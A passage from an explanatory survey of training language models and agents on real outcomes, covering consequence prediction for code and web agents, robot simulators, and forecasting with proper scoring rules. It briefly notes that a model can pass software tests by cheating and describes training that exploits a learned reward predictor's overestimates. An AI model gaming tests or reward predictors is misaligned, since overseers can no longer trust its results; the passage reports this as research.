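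As of late 2026, the most convincing account is that the effect depends on the starting model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between producing complete solutions and being able to carry out the individual steps. If a model already produces complete solutions, RLVR mostly makes them more frequent. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination, but only if some complete solutions turn up during training. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise points out that the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from.

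This account fits most of the results, but Qu tested it only on synthetic tasks. Researchers don't yet know how much a long training run can add to the largest models.

### Is a proof checker part of the world?

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics or puzzles. Sutton objects that mathematics works out the consequences of known rules, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists valid proofs, passed tests and simulator scores together as ways to earn a verifiable reward, but they differ greatly in how much they can teach a model about the world.

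Whether 17 × 24 is 408 doesn't depend on anything that has happened. A proof checker's verdict is still an event, and it can contradict a model's prediction that a proof will pass, so learning from it meets the working test. But a model that worked carefully enough could have found the mistake without the checker. The checker saves the model that work, but provides no information about facts that could have been otherwise.

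Much of DeepSeek-R1's training was less direct than this. Its maths rewards depended on matching reference answers, and its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. If an answer key is wrong, training rewards the mistake. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. A formal proof checker like AlphaProof's needs no answer key, but it can check only proofs written in its formal language.

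Software tests are closer to the world, because the script has to run. Most of what happens still follows from the rules of the programming language, and a careful programmer could tell from the code that an empty file would crash it. But the result can also depend on the computer's speed and memory, or on which version of the language someone installed. People's judgement matters too, since somebody has to decide what to test. DeepSeek had an earlier model write test cases for competition problems, then kept those that agreed with known correct programs and caught incorrect ones. (A model can also pass tests by cheating.)

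Live software has outcomes on both sides of Sutton's line. Whether the invoice script crashes on an empty file follows from its code, but no proof or calculation can show how often customers upload empty files. Outcomes that depend on customers are also much slower to collect. A customer might take months to upload the first empty file, and R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because even the automated evaluations took too long.

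## Can a model learn by predicting what its actions will do?

When the invoice script crashes, the computer prints a message with the faulty line and the type of error. A pass-or-fail reward reduces this message to a zero. A system can learn more from the same crash by predicting what the computer will print, then adjusting its weights to make the actual message more likely.

### Two things to predict

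Suppose an agent has a history *h*ₜ of what it has seen and done. It takes an action *a*ₜ and then observes *o*ₜ₊₁, which might be an error message or a new web page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents with two losses, which in this notation are

imitation: −Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

consequence prediction: −Σ log *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Imitation trains a model to repeat the recorded action, so it helps only if the action was good. In consequence prediction, the model is given the action as input and trained to predict what follows. This doesn't directly make the model more likely to take that action, so it can learn as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one.

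If a model writes four versions of the invoice script and all four crash, it learns nothing from GRPO's rewards. But if each crash prints a 30-token message, consequence prediction gives the model 120 tokens to learn from. Some of them are only wording, but others give the line that failed and the reason.

This learning is grounded, but it doesn't train the model to pursue a goal. A model can learn to predict exactly which dates an airline's website will reject without learning to enter a valid one. Developers therefore combine consequence prediction with imitation or rewards.

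### Predicting what a program does

Meta tried this with software. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights. After pretraining it on 8 trillion tokens, Meta's researchers trained it on another 5 trillion, 30% of which were meant to teach it how software behaves. For part of this data, they ran over 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the variables as each line ran. They also included 3 million attempts by software agents to fix bugs, both successful and failed.

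Here are two lines of code with the kind of correction that a recording provides. The wrong predictions are invented.

| Line of code | Values before it runs | Prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y += y * i` | `y = 2`, `i = 2` | `y = 4` | `y = 6` |
| `first = customers[0]` | `customers = []` | `first = None` | `IndexError` |

The first line adds *y* × *i* to *y*, but the prediction leaves out the addition. The second line looks up the first customer in an empty list. The invoice script might crash this way on an empty file.

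For these functions, the researchers generated the inputs automatically, partly by fuzzing (trying many semi-random values) and partly with another language model. This avoids most of the prize-or-frog problem, because fuzzing doesn't use hidden knowledge to select inputs in a way that would leave out the empty list.

Meta's researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion weights, on different mixtures of data to find out what each kind contributed. They tested whether the models could predict a function's output and whether they could fix real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

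| Additional training data | Outputs predicted correctly | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and line-by-line recordings | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, recordings and agents' attempts | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The line-by-line recordings made the model far better at predicting what code does, but no better at fixing it. To fix a bug, a model has to find the right file and decide what to change, and the recordings don't teach either skill. They also leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as saving a file.

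Training on the agents' attempts did help the model fix bugs. But Meta's researchers trained it to predict both what the agents did and what happened next, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating the agents. The comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of predicting what happened next.

The finished 32-billion-parameter model predicted about 88% of outputs correctly when it wrote out the values line by line. It predicted 94% correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language, but this took more than twice as many tokens. For a short function, it would be easier to run the code. Prediction is more valuable when trying an action is slow, expensive or hard to undo.

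### Predicting what a change will break

Changes to large software systems often take a lot of work to test. Suppose a programmer renames a column in the invoice file from "customer" to "client". The invoice script still passes its tests, but a separate program that emails the invoices looks for the old name and crashes. Running every program that might depend on the file would reveal the problem, but a large company could have thousands of such programs.

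In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which other components a change would break. They changed test systems, ran the affected components and recorded the failures. They often tried several changes from the same starting point, so that differences in the results came from the changes.

The usual alternative is to draw a map of the dependencies between components and flag everything connected to the change. This gives false alarms, since many components keep working after a change, and it misses connections that the map leaves out. Su and colleagues scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of real failures a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and has a maximum of 1. On new synthetic systems, the map scored 0.431 and the trained model 0.571. The map was better than the model on connections it included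 but worse on those it left out, so the two work well together.

Su and colleagues also tested whether this training made a coding agent more useful. The agent had to decide which other components to update before making a change. It started with a score of 1 and lost 0.25 for each component it left broken and 0.05 for each action, including the change itself. In synthetic systems, training on 360 recorded changes raised the average score from 0.721 to 0.773 and cut broken components from 0.60 to 0.36 per task. Judging from the scores, the agent made only slightly more precautionary updates, about 1.7 per task instead of 1.6, so it mainly became better at choosing what to update. In real software libraries, broken components fell from 0.39 to 0.31 per task.

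An agent trained with an adapted version of Meta's method left an average of 0.50 components broken per synthetic task. Meta's method teaches a model to predict what the agent itself will see, and in the invoice example everything the agent sees looks fine. But Su and colleagues adapted the method themselves and used a model with only 3 billion weights, so this isn't a test of Meta's Code World Model. They also say that isolating the effect of learning from consequences would require comparing their training with ordinary fine-tuning.

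More accurate predictions don't always lead to better decisions. An agent choosing between two changes needs to know which will break less, and a model can get this right while being wrong about many individual components. In Su and colleagues' tests, a model's ability to rank pairs of changes was more closely related to the quality of its choices than its F1 score was. When tests required few resources, checking every dependent component could work better than relying on the model's predictions.

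### Pressing the wrong button

A recording of an expert booking a flight shows which buttons to press but not what the other buttons do. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the agent propose several actions of its own at each point in the recording. The environment carries out each one, and the agent learns to predict the result. After that, it learns to copy the expert, using the same weights.

Nobody has to score the agent's actions, which is useful because a website may accept a form without showing whether every entry was right. Zhang and colleagues found that adding this practice to imitation worked better than imitation alone across eight environments, including household tasks described in text, web browsing and tool use. The combination could match imitation alone while using half as many expert recordings or fewer, and it gave agents a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

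They also tried having the agent compare the results of its own actions with the expert's, write an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and train on it. This is less directly grounded, since the agent could observe the results correctly and still explain them wrongly.

Both methods need a way to return to the same point and try something else. A copy of a website can allow this, but a real airline's website may not, because the airline might already have charged for the ticket.

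Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, add consequence prediction to reinforcement learning itself. Their agent learns from the rewards for its attempts, and also from predicting what it saw after each action. The combined loss is

*L* = *L*(reward) + *λL*(prediction),

where *λ* is 1 minus the group's average reward as a share of the maximum. If every attempt fails, *λ* is 1 and prediction has its full weight. If every attempt succeeds, *λ* is 0. The agent doesn't need any extra attempts, because the observations are already in the record.

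The largest gain came on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned from rewards alone, it succeeded on 4.0% of tasks, because it rarely completed a purchase that training could reinforce. Adding prediction raised its success rate to 62.2%. Models that already earned rewards improved less, such as one with 14 billion weights that went from 74.7% to 77.1%.

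Lu and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have helped as much as predicting the real observations. A small Qwen model scored 60.6% with rewards alone and 68.6% with prediction added. It scored only 61.2% when they shuffled the observations so that actions no longer matched their results, and 60.8% when they replaced the observations with random tokens. This is the clearest evidence here that learning what each action leads to can improve how an agent acts.

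The result depended heavily on the choice of loss. With the usual loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token, the same model scored 57.2%, worse than with no prediction. Web pages contain product codes and other text that nobody could predict, and much of the training with this loss goes into them. Training pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is 0.999 for a product code with a probability of 0.001 and 0.8 for a word with a probability of 0.2.

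Lu and colleagues therefore used a loss of 1 − *p*, for which the push is *p*(1 − *p*). This gives 0.001 for the product code and 0.16 for the word. They also ignored any token with a probability above 0.2, treating it as learned well enough. But real surprises also start with low probabilities. If a model gives a crash a 0.1% chance and the script crashes, this loss barely corrects the model.

Another option is to predict only what changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of actions as text, notes that a web page can take up thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few items. A model that predicts the whole page therefore mostly practises copying the parts that stay the same.

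### Choosing between predicted consequences

An agent also has to judge whether a predicted result is good. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that an observation's length doesn't reliably show its importance. Opening a cabinet might produce a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug completes an essential step but produces only a short confirmation. A model that learned only by predicting consequences would spend most of its effort on the cabinet.

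Gao and colleagues combined a model that predicts the next observation with a critic, a network that estimates the chance of completing the task from a given situation. They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The model predicted what each action would lead to, the critic rated the predicted situations, and the agent took the highest-rated action.

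| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the real next observation | 70.4% |

"Untrained" here means an ordinary language model that has not practiced predicting this game. Its predictions, based on what it had learned from text, gave about a third of the benefit of seeing the real result. Training on observed results raised this to about 70%. The exact shares are uncertain because the two models differ by only 4.7 percentage points, or about 13 of the 274 test games.

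The trained model's predictions exactly matched the result 99.7% of the time when that result followed from what the agent had already seen. When an action revealed new objects, the rate fell to 26%. An agent can't deduce what is in a drawer it has never opened, though experience of other kitchens helps it guess. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in games such as ALFWorld. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, the chance of getting 40 steps in a row right would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Gao and colleagues' agent looks only one step ahead and then observes the real result.

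They then used the predictions to train the agent, so that it could act without them afterwards. At each step, the critic rated the predicted results of several proposals, which gave the agent feedback even on actions it hadn't taken. With a similar number of real steps, the agent's success rate on ALFWorld was 87.5%, compared with 63.5% for a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO. On ScienceWorld, a harder game about science experiments, it was 52.9%, compared with 39.3%. The best improved versions of PPO did just as well on ALFWorld without these predictions.

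When Gao and colleagues tried out pairs of actions, the critic picked the better one only 57% of the time. It did much better when the difference was large, choosing correctly in 11 of the 12 pairs where one action led to success in all three trials and the other in none. Their training method therefore keeps comparing the critic's choices with real outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have proved reliable.

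### Robots

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, controls robot arms by predicting what their movements will do. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot arm video paired with records of the arm's movements. The model predicts a compressed description of what the camera will see rather than every pixel. A user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, picks the one that should end closest to the picture, makes the first movement, and repeats the process with a new camera image.

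Meta reported that a robot using V-JEPA 2 could pick up and place objects in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. The model's training was grounded, but when the robot fails to grasp a cup, the model makes a new plan without changing its weights.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained robots on their own successes and failures. Its π*0.6 model, announced in November 2025, starts with people's demonstrations and then practises on real robots, while people sometimes take over to correct it. A second network estimates how well each attempt is going, and training favours actions that raised that estimate. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest, the company reports that this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method includes people's corrections,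 so practice alone may not explain all of the gain.

Physical practice is slow. If a robot needed as many attempts as R1-Zero, about 5.3 million, and each took a minute, it would have to work day and night for ten years. A hundred robots could finish in five or six weeks, but together they would wear out motors and grippers faster, and someone would have to pick up whatever they dropped. A robot can also break things or hurt people while it learns. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agent, it can't always try again from the same point, because some actions, such as spilling a glass of water, can't be undone. Zhu notes that in real environments, attempts may take a lot of resources, and there may be no way to reset the environment and no accurate simulator, which makes exploration much harder.

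A simulator allows millions of attempts without breaking anything, but the robot learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes. Suppose a robot must lift a glass weighing 3 newtons between two fingers, gripping as gently as possible. Friction can hold the glass if each finger presses with a force of at least

*F* = 3/(2*μ*),

where *μ* measures how well the fingers grip the glass. If the simulator sets *μ* at 0.6, the robot learns to press with 2.5 newtons. A wet glass might have a *μ* of only 0.2, which requires 7.5 newtons, so the robot would drop every wet glass. More practice in the same simulator would only make it more consistent at pressing with 2.5 newtons.

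Developers can vary *μ* during training so that the robot practices with both wet and dry glasses. The robot might then learn to notice when a glass starts to slip, or it might learn to press with 7.5 newtons every time, which could crush a paper cup. But this training prepares it only for variations the developers thought to include. Only practice with real glasses can reveal what the simulator left out.

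### When training exploits the predictor

A learned predictor can replace a simulator, but an agent trained on its predictions will tend to choose actions whose value the predictor overestimates. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions that are all worth 0, and the predictor's estimates of their value are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. That estimate is entirely error, but if the agent picks the action, reinforcement learning will make it choose similar actions more often.

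In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models are trained, such as using a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on an advanced graphics processor. They estimated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost more than $16 million.

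To save money, they had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predict how much each proposal would help, and used its predictions as the reward. It based them on the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At first, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. As training continued, this fell to 37%, so the proposal it rated higher was usually the worse one.

One mistake involved an optimiser change for NanoChat, a family of small language models. The predictor forecast an improvement of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but a real experiment gave −1.46. With nothing to correct the predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%.

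To address this, Lin and colleagues paused training from time to time, ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the real results to its prompt. The predictor's weights didn't change, but it had new evidence about the proposals that training was about to reinforce. After the first round of tests, the share of proposals with the NanoChat change fell to 8%. At the end of training, the predictor still picked the better of two proposals 61% of the time.

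After the same number of real experiments, Lin and colleagues got an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte when they tested the highest-rated proposals, and 10.8 when they tested randomly chosen ones. A random sample can easily miss the few overrated proposals that the model is learning to repeat.

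## What happens when real events score the forecasts?

Forecasting is the simplest case of learning from outcomes. A model gives the probability of an event, and the event later happens or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether the forecast sounded reasonable.

Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained. The two matched very closely. When forecasters gave a 70% chance, it rained about 70% of the time. The forecasters had good conditions for learning, because they gave a number every day and soon found out whether it had rained. They also had weather records and computer models, so practice may not explain all of their success.

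Elections and court cases provide slower feedback, and a single result is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been the right number. Training therefore needs a score that, averaged over many events, is best when the forecasts match the true chances.

### Scoring a probability

The most common choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a weather journal in 1950. It equals (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance, given what the forecaster could know, is *q*, the average score is

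*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on the event. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the true chance. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.25.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores don't have it. Suppose the penalty were the distance between *p* and *y*. For the same event, the average penalty would be 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which falls as *p* rises, so the forecaster would do best by forecasting *p* = 1.

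The log score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, like the pretraining loss in the drug trial example. But when actual results determine the score, the best forecast is the share of trials that succeed, rather than the share of writers who say that a trial succeeded.

| Forecast when the true chance is 0.7 | Average Brier score | Average log penalty |
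|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. At a probability of 1, the Brier score rises only to 1, but the log penalty is infinite. Developers who use the log score therefore usually keep forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

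### Practising on the past

Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, and waiting for that many new events, such as elections, would take too long. Developers instead use past events and hide from the model everything written after a chosen date.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, in this way. For each question, they froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date between July 2024 and January 2025. They generated a yes-or-no question that events would settle within days or weeks. The model read articles from before the cutoff, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate language model that did not see the forecasts, read later articles and recorded whether the event had happened.

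The team trained the model using a version of GRPO, with four forecasts for each question and the log score as the reward. The model trained on 160 batches of 32 questions, enough to use each of the 5,120 training questions once.

The team then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The last column of the table below gives the calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the forecasts in each band and the share of those events that happened.

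| Model | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | – |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.721 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.700 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.574 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.683 | 0.191 |

Training on outcomes helped more than using a much larger model, but the model started from a low baseline. Before training, it was barely better than always forecasting 50% by the Brier score, and slightly worse by the log score.

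The improvement probably came more from correcting the model's confidence than from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a group of forecasts averages 0.8 but only 60% of the events happen, moving every forecast to 0.6 lowers the Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. The starting model's average gap was 0.218, so closing the gaps alone would have lowered its score by at least about 0.218², or 0.047, which is roughly two thirds of the total improvement. Better-calibrated forecasts are still useful, since someone deciding whether to buy insurance needs to know how likely a flood is.

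All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions, so the company has an interest in the result. It has published the training data and the model, which lets other researchers check the result.

### When the answer leaks

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that outcomes can leak through the material the model reads or through its pretraining data.

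A web search with a date limit can still reveal what happened later, because publishers update old articles and search engines may rank pages using later information. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, and gave their model only articles from at least a month before each question's settlement date. They also had a language model write questions from news reports, and more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer. When they trained on questions without removing these leaks, the model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

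The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 a developer collects questions that events have already settled, including "Will the minister resign before 2030?" Because that question was settled so early, the answer is almost certainly yes. To avoid this, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, tested their model only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led the model to memorise the results.

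Leaks through pretraining are harder to rule out. *Future-as-Label* reports that all of its training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff. But as Chandak and colleagues point out, Qwen3's developers haven't published a cutoff, and they released the model in April 2025, after many of these events. Qwen3 models give inconsistent cutoff dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because the starting model was pretrained on the same text and still did little better than a constant forecast of 50%.

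*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several claims, mostly from 2024, that language models had nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Later analyses found that some of these studies had tested too few questions, asked about events covered in the models' training data, or gave the models access to articles published after the event.

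### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A model that reads the news to find out what happened will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose it records the wrong result for 5% of events, at random. Events with a true chance of 70% will appear to happen 68% of the time, which matters little. But events with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen 5.9% of the time, because 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059. A forecaster trained on these records would learn to give these rare events about six times their true probability.

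The 5% is a guess, but probably a reasonable one. When Chandak and colleagues gave a language model the source articles for their training questions, its answers matched the recorded ones 95% of the time.

Some errors are systematic. If a small company cancels a product and no newspaper reports it, the records may show that the product was never cancelled. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that their system can't settle with high confidence, which removes some mistakes but also favours events that journalists cover. As in the drug trial example, what people choose to write about can still affect what the model learns, even though the outcomes are real.

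### Five scoring rules

Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for forecasting the true probability. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of rule still matters by training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B separately with five of them. Each model was trained on the same 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others.

The table includes a measure called AUC. If we pick at random one event that happened and one that didn't, AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to the one that happened.

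| Reward | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

A constant 50% is too easy a comparison, because only 28.5% of the test events happened. A forecaster who knew this rate and gave it every time would get a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or about 0.204. The starting model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage. As with *Future-as-Label*, calibration improved much more than the ability to tell which events would happen.

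The weakest rule, Beta(8,8), puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so if the correct forecast is 3%, the model gains almost nothing by moving there from 10%. Most of the events in this dataset didn't happen, so many of the best forecasts were probably low. A rule can therefore give the correct forecast the best expected score and still barely reward the model for moving toward it.

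The other differences are too small to show which rule is best. The main comparison trained only one model per rule, and when the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random starting points, small differences in overall score changed between runs. A more stable difference was that the log reward mainly reduced random variation in the forecasts, while the Brier reward led the model to use more of the relevant information.

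### How one division causes overconfidence

Training with a proper scoring rule can still produce bad forecasts if the training procedure changes the scores. GRPO, for example, calculates the advantage by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores as a last step. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models extremely overconfident about events that involve chance.

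Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model makes four forecasts, two of 0.7 and two of 0.9. Using the negative Brier score as the reward, the advantages are:

| Forecast | If it happens (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, without the division | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.9, without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.7, with the division | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
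| 0.9, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training favours 0.7, because the occasional large penalty for forecasting 0.9 outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes a small gain count as much as a large loss, so training favours whichever forecast is closer to the result more often, which here is 0.9. In a group with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.99, training would favour 0.99 for the same reason, and would keep pushing the model towards certainty.

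Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own probability. With the division, the model forecast 1%, the lowest value available, for every event less likely than 50%, and 99%, the highest, for every event more likely than that. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real gene experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy on the yes-or-no predictions hardly changed (67% and 68%), because 70% and 99% both count as "yes", so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

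Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of world events. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. In one case the model treated it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, and gave this a probability of exactly 0. But removing the division made the model sometimes write gibberish or switch to Chinese mid-sentence, so the team added penalties for this.

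The division is less of a problem in mathematics, because the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on chance. A method that works well for proofs and code may therefore need changes before it can be used to train models on most real-world events.

### Questions without a list of answers

A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by luck, which makes the rewards noisy. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They generated about 52,000 such questions from about 248,000 news articles. The model gave its best answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

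A proper scoring rule alone worked poorly. The rule gives 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated probability. If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which peaks at *q*² when *p* = *q*. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, that peak is only 0.0025, barely more than the 0 the model gets by answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0. The trained model answered this way on about 40% of questions.

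Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. The highest expected reward for the long shot then becomes 0.05 + 0.0025, so guessing is worthwhile. The bonus doesn't depend on *p*, so the model still does best by stating the true probability. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. Rewarding correct answers alone gave poor calibration, because that reward didn't depend on the stated probability.

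On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, the 8-billion-weight OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger. Its training also improved its calibration on ordinary factual questions. However, all the forecasting questions came from the news, and newspapers sometimes report an event late, after other articles have already given clues.

### Learning what to look up

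A search program chooses the articles that OpenForecaster receives. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide what to look for and to return to the question as new information comes in, as a human forecaster would. The model searches dated news articles, reads the ones it selects, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible answer. It does this at several dates before the event, and each forecast is scored separately when the result is known, so one event can provide several training examples.

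The team started with GLM-4.5-Air, a language model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 events with forecast dates from August 2025 onwards. The outcomes therefore can't have been in its pretraining data, which is a stronger safeguard than the one in *Future-as-Label*.

They tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

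| Forecaster | Brier score | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained with one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained with several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Using several dates helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 when the result was more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. A notebook that carried the model's notes from one date to the next didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training never rewarded a note for improving a later forecast.

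To find out what the model had learned, the researchers varied which articles the original and trained models read. When both read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When the same model read the articles the trained model had found instead of those the original model had found, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore improved the model's ability to turn evidence into probabilities much more than its ability to find evidence. Over half of the trained model's advantage remained even when neither model had any articles to read.

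The trained model was still well behind the crowd's forecasts for the same events. On average (a geometric mean), the probability it gave the actual result was about 67% of the crowd's, up from 48% before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model, did equally well without this training, so starting with a better model is evidently another way to improve forecasts.

### Models against people

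Questions about events that haven't happened yet are the fairest test, because there is no answer to leak. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions. Lee and colleagues report its results from the summer of 2024. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a combined Brier score of 0.096. The public's median forecast scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122.

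In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says the institute announced that by July 2026 AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. "Parity" here means that the results showed no statistically clear difference, though a small one could still exist.

Tournament results also changed quickly. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass its ordinary users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September. It was the first time an AI had won. Telling the Future, written before that result, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and argues that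 they can't establish that AI is as good as people. Still, it would now be hard to argue that only people can forecast world events well.

These successes don't show how much the systems learned from outcomes. Hindustan Times attributes a lot of the improvement to larger language models. The best systems also use several companies' models, which research parts of a question and debate the answer, and some have access to data behind paywalls. Developers replay past questions and change a system's instructions when its forecasts were wrong. This feeds outcomes back into the system, but the developers make the correction, and the model's weights don't change.

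Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, remain harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the institute found AI significantly worse at them about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

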